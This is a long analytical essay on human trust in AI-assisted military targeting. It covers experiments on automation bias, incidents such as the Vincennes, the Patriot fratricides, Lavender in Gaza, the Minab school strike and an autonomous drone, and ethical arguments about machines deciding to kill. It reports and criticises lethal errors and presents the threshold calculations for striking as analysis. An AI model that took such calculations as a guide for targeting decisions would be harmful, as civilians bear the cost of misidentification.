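The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often trainees chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes, and note that the briefing had warned them the labels could be wrong. They say this challenges both optimists and pessimists, because both assume soldiers will take notice of the software's output.

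With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a fairly large effect. In the clearer version of one set of clips, the published estimates imply that trainees chose correctly about 70 per cent of the time on average. Given the margin of error around their effect, correct labels could have raised that figure to about 78 per cent or lowered it to about 61.

The trainees also judged these clips poorly by eye. If the estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that trainees chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when he had a camera, which means they usually shot the man with the camera. A correct label could have prevented this, so ignoring the labels was harmful in those scenes. Ignoring them was still reasonable overall, because the experiment used as many incorrect labels as correct ones.

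### What officers say they would trust

Lushenko asked officers what kind of military AI they would trust, rather than watching them use it. In October 2023 he surveyed nearly one hundred students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which future generals and admirals come. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary and rated their trust on a five-point scale. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated it. This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature changes the ratings on average while the others vary.

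The officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence and protecting forces than for strikes. On a scale adjusted to run from zero to one, their average trust was 0.68 for intelligence collection and 0.66 for protection. Increasing precision from the lowest level in the survey to the highest raised trust by 0.11. Officers also trusted AI more when people kept some control, when fewer civilians died, when it contributed more to the mission, and when its use followed international rules.

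Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which is close to what philosophers call reliance. But he described to officers how the technology had performed, including how many people had died. A high trust rating may therefore express approval of those results as much as confidence that they will happen again. An operator has to decide before knowing the results. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko quotes an officer who would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. That officer was weighing lives against one another, and he could not have worked out how to weigh them from a more accurate estimate of the system's reliability.

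Lushenko surveyed the officers he could reach, and he says that they do not represent the US military. A month later he put the same questions to nearly 500 students training to become officers at universities across the United States. These cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept systems that misidentified more targets, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission. This seems to conflict with the caution of the West Point cadets, but the two studies asked for different things. A person can accept an error-prone weapon in a questionnaire and still reject its assessment of a particular aircraft.

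### Why the experiments disagree

Whether people could check the advice probably explains a good deal of the difference between these results. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's opinion, and they mostly deferred to it. The West Point cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, and they deferred to wrong advice about one time in twelve. The Australian trainees watched the scene themselves and gave the labels no measurable attention. These studies differ in too many respects for the pattern to prove much, but Horowitz and Kahn found something similar within a single experiment, where participants changed their answers somewhat more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined hidden features with less time, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

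If people avoid being misled by wrong advice by checking it, the Australian result offers little reassurance about software that scores people from their phone records. The analyst in Airwars's fictional strike cannot tell by looking at Christo whether he belongs to an armed group, and his file is not an independent check on his score because both came from the same system. In this respect she is closer to Holbrook's participants than to a gunner who can clearly see a man and a rifle.

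The stakes also differed. Nothing depended on the aircraft task, and cadets took advice from an AI about as readily as from a person. The Israeli participants had to decide whether to approve a strike, and they trusted the machine less than a person, especially when many civilians would be harmed. Perhaps people care more about having a human source when they may have to justify a death. But the deaths were imaginary, and participants who know researchers are studying their judgement may be more careful than they would be at the end of a long shift.

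The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. The Israeli study compared a system with human officers, so it could show whether people preferred one to the other. The Australian study compared labels with no labels, so it could show only whether the labels changed anything. A soldier might prefer a human spotter to software and still make fewer mistakes with the software than with no help, so these two results would not conflict. Lushenko compared imaginary machines with each other, so his results cannot show whether officers would follow any of them too often.

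Warnings may also have mattered. The Australian trainees learned at the outset that labels could be wrong, while many of the people in the aircraft task read that their adviser had been extensively tested. In both cases, the researchers made the advice wrong about as often as it was right, so it deserved no weight in a choice between two answers. Such experiments are good for detecting when people follow bad advice, but they can't show whether the same people would learn to rely on a good adviser, which calibration also requires.

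None of the experiments lasted long enough to test whether a long record of accuracy leads people to trust a system too much. The West Point survey took about twelve minutes, and the Australian trainees watched twelve short clips. Someone who has found the software correct on 3,000 names in a row may treat the next name very differently from a cadet who first saw the software ten minutes ago. The disputed reports of staff approving targets in Gaza within seconds concern people who used a system repeatedly during a war. Those reports could be true even if participants in a short, well-run experiment were careful.

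### Whether explanations and training help

In the Israeli study, the gap between human and machine sources closed when participants got more information about the grounds for a recommendation. The abstract that Schneier reproduces adds that such "explainable AI" features led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. According to the reader's summary on Schneier's blog, participants in the second experiment saw three points of source data for each strike, so they could judge more than the machine's conclusion. If the software lists a meeting that an officer knows never took place, she can reject the target whatever she thinks of AI in general.

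An explanation improves calibration only if it helps people tell right advice from wrong. Suppose officers accept 60 per cent of a system's recommendations, whether correct or wrong, and explanations raise that to 80 per cent in both cases. The officers are less averse to the system, but they also approve more of its mistakes, because the explanations persuaded them without helping them judge the advice. Their calibration would improve if they accepted 80 per cent of the correct recommendations and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Experiments therefore need to vary whether the advice is correct as well as whether it is explained.

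Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people, especially those who knew little about AI, were more likely to misplace their trust when explanations were very simple or took a lot of mental effort to follow. The most effective designs in that research prompted people to question an output and verify it independently. A targeting program could, for example, prompt an analyst to record her own view before it displays a score. This step takes time, and an army that bought the software for speed may be tempted to remove it.

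Training might help in at least two ways, by teaching people about AI and by making them better at the task itself. Teaching them about AI calls for care, because Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a modest background in it changed their answers more often than those with almost none. If that reflects overconfidence, a one-day introduction to AI could make officers more trusting without making them better judges of when the software fails. Training in the task looks more promising. In the same survey, people who had done better when practising were less likely to change their answers, and someone who can recognise an aircraft has her own reason to reject bad advice.

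The West Point results don't show whether either kind of training worked, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. An army could learn more by randomly choosing half the members of a course to practise with the actual software for several weeks, including on cases where it fails, with prompt feedback on each. Both halves would then work through the same files, writing down their own judgement of each before seeing advice that was right for some files and wrong for others. If the training worked, the trained half would follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice than the other half.

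## What happened when forces relied on machines in war

In war, nobody assigns software to staff at random, as a researcher would in an experiment, and attackers may never learn which of its outputs were wrong. Investigators can still sometimes reconstruct what a machine displayed, what its users believed and how long they had to decide. The best reconstructions are of two older disasters, because armed forces published findings on both. Most public knowledge about Gaza, Iran and Zaporizhzhia comes from unnamed officials or from one side in the war.

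### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. The ship carried Aegis, a network of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter descending to attack. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired, and they destroyed the airliner nine miles away, killing all 290 people aboard.

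For the navy's own inquiry, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team examined the ship's data tapes and found that Aegis had tracked the plane correctly. The resulting report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support the claim, often made in retellings, that the crew overrode the computer. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with what Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public. Crowe had described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the civilian air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at between 400 and 475 miles an hour.

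Aegis supplied the plane's position, speed, altitude and transponder replies, but it did not identify the plane as an airliner. The crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. One sailor linked it to a military transponder code that probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, where his equipment was still set to receive signals. Others called out a falling altitude while the recorded altitude was rising. The crew therefore misread the data rather than rejecting a correct recommendation.

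Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty thought that stress, and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to an expected attack, may have played a major part. The displays did not help, because the large screens left out altitude and an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small one. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from early leaks that the blame had fallen on the operators. But the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, then announced changes to the displays as well as psychological testing for their operators.

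Captain Rogers trusted his crew, as commanders normally must, and they gave him wrong information. Fogarty's team thought that he might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's system alone. But Rogers did not know that the system and his crew disagreed, so this is a poor example of algorithm aversion.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

In Iraq fifteen years later, the software made the mistake and people acted on it. Patriot is an American ground-based air and missile defence system whose software classifies what its radar detects. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew, after the software classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the radar. A Patriot radar later locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar, though nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed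 its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. The software's criteria for that type of missile were broad and took little account of which missiles Iraq had. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

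Talbert (2026) writes in *The Triage Trap* that Patriot crews trusted the automatic classifications over human observations that contradicted them. The British findings suggest that the crew that shot down the Tornado had few such observations, because their battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived. The crew did trust the software too much, but they were following their training.

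The Pentagon's Defense Science Board also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation in its 2005 review of the system's performance. The board noted that allied aircraft had made about 41,000 flights within range of some sixty Patriot units, which gave the radars millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Iraq had launched only a handful of ballistic missiles at the units. Over three million such observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce three mistakes. By the 3/n rule, engineers would have needed about three million trials without a failure to show beforehand that the rate was even that low.

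### Lavender in Gaza

Israel has used several AI systems in Gaza. One of them, the Gospel, recommends targets that commanders and analysts can verify or reject, according to the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024). The paper warns that very little about these programmes is public. The most disputed system is Lavender, which six Israeli intelligence officers described in accounts published in April 2024 by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. By their account, officers often spent about twenty seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

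If both figures are right and apply to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The error rate reportedly came from a check of several hundred names. If the check covered 300, sampling error alone means the number of wrong entries could be anywhere from roughly 2,500 to 5,000. Checking a target's sex would not catch any of the men marked by mistake. A system can make this many mistakes while wrongly marking only a small share of civilians. If Gaza had half a million adult men who were not militants, 3,700 would be fewer than one in a hundred of them.

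The twenty seconds are easier to judge beside what a longer check would have taken:

| Time for each name | Total for 37,000 names | Eight-hour days for one officer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 206 hours | about 26 |
| 5 minutes | about 3,083 hours | about 385 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | about 2,313 |

Twenty officers spending half an hour on each name could have checked them all in about 116 working days. That is a long time at the start of a war but not impossible, so if the reports are accurate, the army chose the short check.

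The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. This does not entirely contradict the officers' accounts, because officers can treat scores in a database as decisions whatever the written procedure requires. But outsiders have neither the list nor a record of the checks, so the figures remain claims by unnamed sources.

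In December 2024 a New York Times investigation covered the rules for strikes as well as the software. It reported that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to twenty civilian lives in each strike, including strikes on fighters whom Israel had not previously treated as a priority. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) relays intelligence sources' accounts of how many civilian deaths the army would tolerate to kill one senior militant. Because the attackers expected civilians to die under such allowances, those deaths were not false positives.

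By the officers' account, automation bias may not explain even the wrong names. If the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong and told its staff to proceed anyway, it had accepted the error rate rather than overestimated the software's accuracy.

### Maven and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

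The public findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". The White House dismissed the report.

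The Pentagon began its own investigation in March, but in October officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public therefore knows the findings mainly from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Their account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

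The school reportedly stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images suggest that it had been walled off by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a report that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. If they did, either the images were older than reported or someone failed to recognise what was in them, because the pitch was there by 2018.

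Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier wars. The officials say that Maven cut much of this work to minutes, and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied on it too much. These staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Maven's maker, Palantir, says that identifying flaws in the intelligence is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

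Moffett notes that officials have blamed outdated data rather than the technology. They could be right even if staff also relied too much on Maven. Planners without AI would have found the same wrong entry in the database, and might have spent longer looking at it or just copied it onto a list by hand. If some staff using Maven took the absence of a warning as evidence that the entry was current, they trusted it to do a job that nobody had shown it could do, which is a form of automation bias.

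The officials also say that the defence secretary had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 per cent, leaving one of ten people at Central Command, and that nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says they have already found anomalies. These functions could probably find an old note like the analyst's only if someone had connected them to the system that held it.

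It is less certain how large a part language models played. A commentary in War on the Rocks states that Maven helped generate and prioritise targets and was running Claude, a model made by Anthropic, a company in dispute with the Pentagon. No official has publicly said whether a language model processed the Minab file, so blaming Claude for the strike would go beyond the evidence.

### A drone in Zaporizhzhia

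On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a nineteen-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for the New York Times that no pilot was guiding it. According to Ukrainian officers and experts, its operators programmed it to fly to that petrol station and then pick its exact target by itself, most likely a propane tank, but it crashed into a wall on the way.

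Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists evidence of autonomy from the wreckage and from the way the drones flew. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the six or so that flew together transmitted no radio signals. Ukrainian experts say the computer from the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so they could examine its stored terrain images and target-recognition code. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two other drones in the campaign had carried its small Jetson Orin computers. But the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and those who examined it work for, or alongside, one side in the war. The account is detailed and plausible, but no neutral investigator has confirmed it.

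People chose the petrol station, and on the Ukrainian account the drone's software was searching for tanks of gas and failed to get past a wall. It would therefore be misleading to say that the drone decided to kill three people. Moffett argues that treating all fuel containers as targets is probably a war crime in itself. Under the Pentagon's definition, the weapon was arguably only semi-autonomous, because its operators had selected a small group of objects in one place. But nobody chose the particular tank or had time to intervene once the drone was on its way. A pilot with a live picture might have steered around the wall or seen people running, but might also have crashed or aimed at them.

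One expert told Kramer that developers had trained the drone in virtual reality. If they expected that training to teach it to find its way between real buildings, they trusted their simulator too much. But the Russians were apparently testing the weapon, and may have launched it knowing how often it would crash.

### Less time for each target

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery had little time to decide because something seemed to be flying towards them. The school at Minab was a stationary building, and officials say time was short there because the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, with more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours.

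When software finds targets faster, an army has less time to check each one unless it adds reviewers or delays its attacks. Ten officers working eight hours each can spend 48 minutes on each of 100 targets, but less than five on each of 1,000. According to the commentary in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure assumes that one team handles the targets one after another and starts on the day of the attack. Twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for each target, and planners chose at least some of the targets, including Minab, beforehand.

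In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI. Giving reviewers more time would not be enough either if they spent it rereading the same file. An officer who spent an hour on the Minab entry would still have read that the site belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, while ten minutes with a recent photograph might have shown her the football pitch.

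War on the Rocks proposes using one AI to challenge another's recommendations during planning. A program could search for schools near every target without fatigue. This check would be much better if the program used maps, photographs and notes that the first program had not used.

### Options the commander never sees

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, thinks people debating automation bias overlook an earlier stage, when software removes options before an officer sees them. He calls this the "triage trap". An officer with automation bias gives too much weight to one of several options, but in the triage trap she is shown only one, such as a building in a bright box. She can approve or reject it, but has no way of knowing that the program ranked a second building almost as highly, or that the evidence also fitted a harmless explanation.

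He describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team was using AI to monitor a hotel's cameras for a man, who slipped out of a side door in a simple disguise with his head down. The program gave that camera's pictures a low priority and showed the team better matches from elsewhere. An analyst found him only after another sensor suggested he had left, when she rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk.

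Staff have always chosen what their commanders see, because no general has time to look at every photograph. A commander can ask an intelligence officer what she left out and why, and may learn from her hesitation. When software makes the selection, the commander can find this out only if the designers made it keep the rejected options and show them. Talbert wants military doctrine to require this for some decisions, even when it takes longer. He accepts that missile defence may have to run at machine speed.

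He also suggests that the person who finds a target should not authorise the attack, and that software should show its confidence only after an analyst has recorded a first judgement. Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it, and the officer who authorises a strike should have to write one sentence explaining why the target qualifies. These measures would slow down thoughtless approval, but the written explanation might not have saved the school, because anyone who believed the database could honestly have written "This is a Revolutionary Guard naval facility." Having different people find the target and approve the strike would not have helped much either if both were reading the same record.

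### More destruction without more mistakes

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that even software that never misidentified anyone could make a war more destructive. The law of war does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than the law allows, partly out of mercy or prudence and partly because they could not find them all. Software makes targets much easier to find, which brings an army's attacks closer to the legal maximum.

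In Shereshevsky's comparison, people find 100 lawful targets a year, while software would find fifty a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose every target is a real military one, each attack kills one civilian, and a lawyer judges each attack proportionate. Attacking all the targets people find would kill 100 civilians a year, and attacking all those the software finds would kill 18,250. Tests of the software's accuracy would not detect this difference. The proportionality rule would not prevent the additional deaths either, because commanders apply it to each attack and not to the year's total.

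A real army would run short of bombs, aircraft or targets worth bombing well before it had attacked everything on such a list. Destroying military targets quickly might also end a war sooner. But a lawful attack can still be a mistake. Under British doctrine, the legal adviser advises on whether the force could strike, and the policy adviser on whether it should. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in touch with a faction exploring a ceasefire. Killing him would probably end the talks. If a staff finds two targets a week, somebody will probably raise this, but a staff that finds fifty a day may barely consider whether to strike at all.

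Shereshevsky and Shany consider tightening the rule of proportionality for attacks that use such software. The law could presume that a strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or could permit such strikes only against especially valuable targets. Shereshevsky admits that a valuable target would be hard to define, and that defenders might respond by hiding more of their forces among civilians.

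He presents the argument as theory and says nobody yet knows whether armies without the software would destroy much less. The order reported from Gaza bears on this question because people decided to pursue lower-ranking fighters and to accept more civilian deaths in doing so. Software may have made the order practical by supplying the names. But air forces flattened whole cities in the Second World War without such software, when their commanders were willing to attack areas instead of finding individual targets.

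## Whether a decision to kill demands more than reliability

Banks use fallible software to refuse loans, and hospitals use it to read scans. Both accept some mistakes in return for speed and, they hope, better decisions on average. Anyone who thinks that reliability is enough in these cases but not in targeting must explain how killing differs.

### What makes these mistakes worse

A bank that wrongly freezes an account can unfreeze it and pay compensation, but an army that kills a shopkeeper by mistake can only compensate his relatives. An officer's two possible mistakes are therefore very unequal. She cannot reverse a mistaken killing, but if she wrongly holds fire on a fighter, she can often attack him the following week with better information, unless he is about to launch a rocket.

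The shopkeeper also never chose to depend on the software. A climber who trusts a bad rope falls herself, so she has good reason to inspect it, but an officer who trusts a bad target list is usually unharmed. Pedestrians never agreed to depend on a stranger's brakes either, but they use the roads too, and they can sue the driver or vote for stricter inspections. People in a town across the border mostly can't do any of this. The army benefits from the correct strikes and decides how many errors to accept, though it rarely suffers from them.

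Soldiers often never learn that they hit the wrong people. Ramos found out from a panicked radio call that his platoon had fired at the wrong place. He got that call because the people the platoon hit were Rangers. If the bullets had hit a family of herders, nobody would have radioed him.

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes from a list produced by software, 100 of them kill the wrong person, and the army discovers ten of these mistakes. Its records will suggest that the software is right 99 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 90. Staff who base their trust on those records will trust the software far too much, even if they reason well from what they know. They also learn little from the strikes they refuse, since a man they spare may never do anything that shows which side he was on. An informer's record has the same gaps. The army could reduce them by investigating a random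 sample of its strikes, including those that nobody has complained about.

### How sure an attacker should be

A simple calculation shows how the cost of a mistake affects the certainty an attacker needs. Let B be the good that a correct strike does, C the harm that a wrong one does, and p the probability that the target is correct. On average, a strike gains pB and loses (1 − p)C. It does more good than harm only if pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

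p > C/(B + C).

If a wrong strike is as bad as a correct one is good, the attacker need only be more than 50 per cent sure that the strike is correct. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad, the attacker must be more than 90 per cent sure, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, more than 99 per cent sure.

The intelligence officers who described Lavender said that about one name in ten on its list was wrong. By the formula, an army that knew this and struck people based on the list alone would be acting as though killing the wrong man were at most nine times as bad as killing the right one was good.

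Some harm happens whether or not the target is correct. For example, bystanders may be likely to die in either case. If D is that harm, the threshold rises to (C + D)/(B + C). With B at 1, C at 9 and D at 0.5, it rises from 90 to 95 per cent. Once D is as large as B, no degree of certainty is enough.

The formula also compares attacking only with doing nothing, not with waiting. Suppose an officer is 92 per cent sure of a target and her threshold is 90. Attacking now has an expected value of 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9, or 0.20. But if a drone could identify the man with certainty within an hour, with a 30 per cent chance of losing him in the meantime, waiting would have an expected value of 0.70 × 0.92 × 1, or about 0.64. She should wait, even though she is above her threshold for attacking.

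A larger problem is that the formula permits strikes that the law forbids. If killing a senior commander did 100 units of good and killing the wrong man did 9 units of harm, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, and an army could kill someone who was very probably a civilian. If 95 per cent of the men in a village were fighters, an officer with a 90 per cent threshold could shoot any man there without knowing anything else about him.

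Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must presume that they are. The protocol does not specify how much doubt is required, and if any doubt were enough, almost every attack would be prohibited. In its judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone with the attacker's information could reasonably have believed that the target was a fighter. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023.

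On this approach, an attacker needs grounds for believing that this particular man is a fighter, and weak grounds are not enough even if he might be someone important. A program's score might provide sufficient grounds if the officer knew what it was based on and how often similar scores were wrong.

### The case for machines

So far, none of this favours people over machines, because a soldier's mistakes are as irreversible as a program's. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could make fewer mistakes. He expects them to follow the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. In a statement published by The World (2013), he said his research assumes that war is inevitable and that armies will eventually use autonomous systems in it. Arkin acknowledges that the US Army Research Office paid for part of the work.

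A robot need not protect itself, so at a checkpoint it could wait to see whether an approaching car stops, while a frightened soldier might fire. It would not act out of revenge for a dead friend, and it could combine data from more sensors than a person can follow. Arkin also thinks it need not distort new information to fit its expectations, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. Robots working alongside soldiers could report any crimes they observed, and their presence might prevent some.

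Arkin's argument applies best to the checkpoint. An analyst confirming names in an office is in no danger, so replacing her with a program would not prevent mistakes caused by fear. Software can also have something like a false expectation built in. The Patriot system's criteria for an enemy missile were so broad that a friendly Tornado met them. A program has no wish for revenge, but people set its limits. In the Israeli experiments, participants who felt vengeful approved more strikes, and someone in that mood could also set a program's threshold too low.

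A machine would also lack the reluctance to kill that many soldiers seem to feel. Arkin cites a wartime study of 400 American soldiers in which 80 per cent had the opportunity to fire at enemy positions during an engagement but only 15 per cent did. Historians have questioned how its author, S. L. A. Marshall, arrived at such figures. If the figures are even roughly right, many men survived because someone on the other side would not shoot. A robot that fired whenever the rules allowed would kill people whom soldiers would have spared, though Arkin lists the soldiers' reluctance among human failings.

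Arkin relies on a US Army mental-health survey for evidence of how soldiers behave. The Army anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. The survey was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants by unnecessarily damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all of them as insurgents. Well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. Those who were very angry were about twice as likely to have mistreated someone, which supports Arkin's point about emotion.

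Published figures from the survey differ somewhat. Arkin reports that 45 per cent of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, which leaves 55 per cent who did. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives the share who would report it as 44 per cent. On either figure, at least 45 per cent of soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for such an act.

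These answers are disturbing, but they don't show that a machine would do better. The survey asked soldiers whether they had kicked people or broken things, not whether they had shot the wrong person, and it had no comparison with robots doing the same work. Soldiers can also improve. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade in Iraq whose leaders discussed film scenes of ethical dilemmas with their own troops. Before this training, 13.6 per cent of 397 soldiers reported having damaged property unnecessarily. About three months after it, 5.0 per cent of 421 reported doing so. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent.

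The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who have recently heard the right answer may be more likely to give it. Still, a fair test of Arkin's claim would compare machines with soldiers who have had such training. Arkin wrote that it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed, and that programs still needed to get better at distinguishing fighters from civilians.

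Ramos doubts that machines can do this in close combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks it takes judgement rather than computation to tell which. But he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is less to confuse them. His objection is therefore largely about reliability. Other critics argue that it would be wrong to let even a very reliable machine decide whether to kill.

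### Whether proportionality needs moral judgement

An attacker who expects to harm civilians must judge whether the harm would be excessive, which facts alone cannot settle. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) starts from the view, common in moral philosophy, that no set of rules can replace moral judgement. If machines can only follow rules, they will sometimes choose wrongly even with perfect information. Suppose a rule allows up to six civilian deaths to destroy a store of rockets in a community centre. The rule would permit the attack even if the six people next door were the town's only doctors, a case its writer may never have imagined.

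One reply is that newer software does not follow rules that anyone wrote. A model trained on thousands of decisions by experienced commanders might treat the doctors as those commanders would. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) calls it plausible that robots will lack capacities people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. But a system might not need empathy to predict what empathetic people would decide.

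It is harder to see how anyone could test such a model, because testers have no established answer to whether six deaths were excessive. Experienced commanders disagree about such cases, so a test would mostly measure how closely the model agreed with the commanders the testers chose.

The argument therefore depends on what machines can do. It gives no reason to reject a machine that could judge proportionality as well as a wise commander, and little reason to reject a weapon that attacks only where there are no civilians. For other attacks, it is a good reason to have a person decide how much civilian harm a target is worth, close enough to the attack to learn about the doctors.

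### Whether killing must be done for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues have another argument that does not depend on how well the machine performs. It goes roughly like this:

1. A person who kills in war should do so for the right reasons, such as protecting others from an unjust attack.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because nothing strikes it as a consideration for or against killing.
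3. So it is wrong in one respect to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if it chooses exactly the people a good soldier would have chosen.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise by imagining a racist who becomes a soldier because he wants to kill members of a group he hates. He obeys orders and kills only lawful targets, but many people would still object to sending him. They also imagine a sociopath who cannot appreciate moral reasons, and they think it would be much worse for an army to recruit such people as a policy than to let in a few by accident. The sociopath is the closer comparison to a machine, since a machine doesn't hate anyone.

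Some of our unease about these soldiers probably comes from expecting them to commit a crime eventually. This expectation is hard to set aside just because a philosopher says they won't, so our reactions to the examples may partly reflect our views about reliability. Under the first premise, we would also have to condemn many ordinary soldiers, such as those in Iraq who said they fought for their friends or out of fear. Purves and colleagues could reply that these men were at least capable of acting for better reasons, so an officer could have appealed to those reasons.

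Another reply is that only the reasons of the people who launch the weapon matter, as with an artillery shell. But an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, selects its victims, and the officer who launched it may have had no reason for it to kill one man rather than another.

This distinction has an awkward consequence for landmines, which Purves and colleagues accept. A mine that could recognise and spare civilians would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons, a serious objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, which makes no choice. They add that the new mine would be better at sparing civilians, and that this has to be weighed against the objection. They think there is always something wrong with letting a machine decide whom to kill, but that large enough benefits could outweigh it.

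### Whether dignity requires a person to decide

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations from 2010 to 2016, was more concerned with what a machine does to the person it kills. He and the philosopher Peter Asaro argue that everyone, including an enemy soldier who may lawfully be killed, deserves to be recognised as a person whose life matters. In their view, this means that someone who understands what death is must consider whether the killing is necessary and be able to show mercy. They argue that a machine cannot do this, so it treats people as objects even when it identifies them correctly. Heyns emphasised that its target has nobody to appeal to. Asaro compared the decision to a trial, in which a person should weigh the evidence even if a program could predict the verdict accurately.

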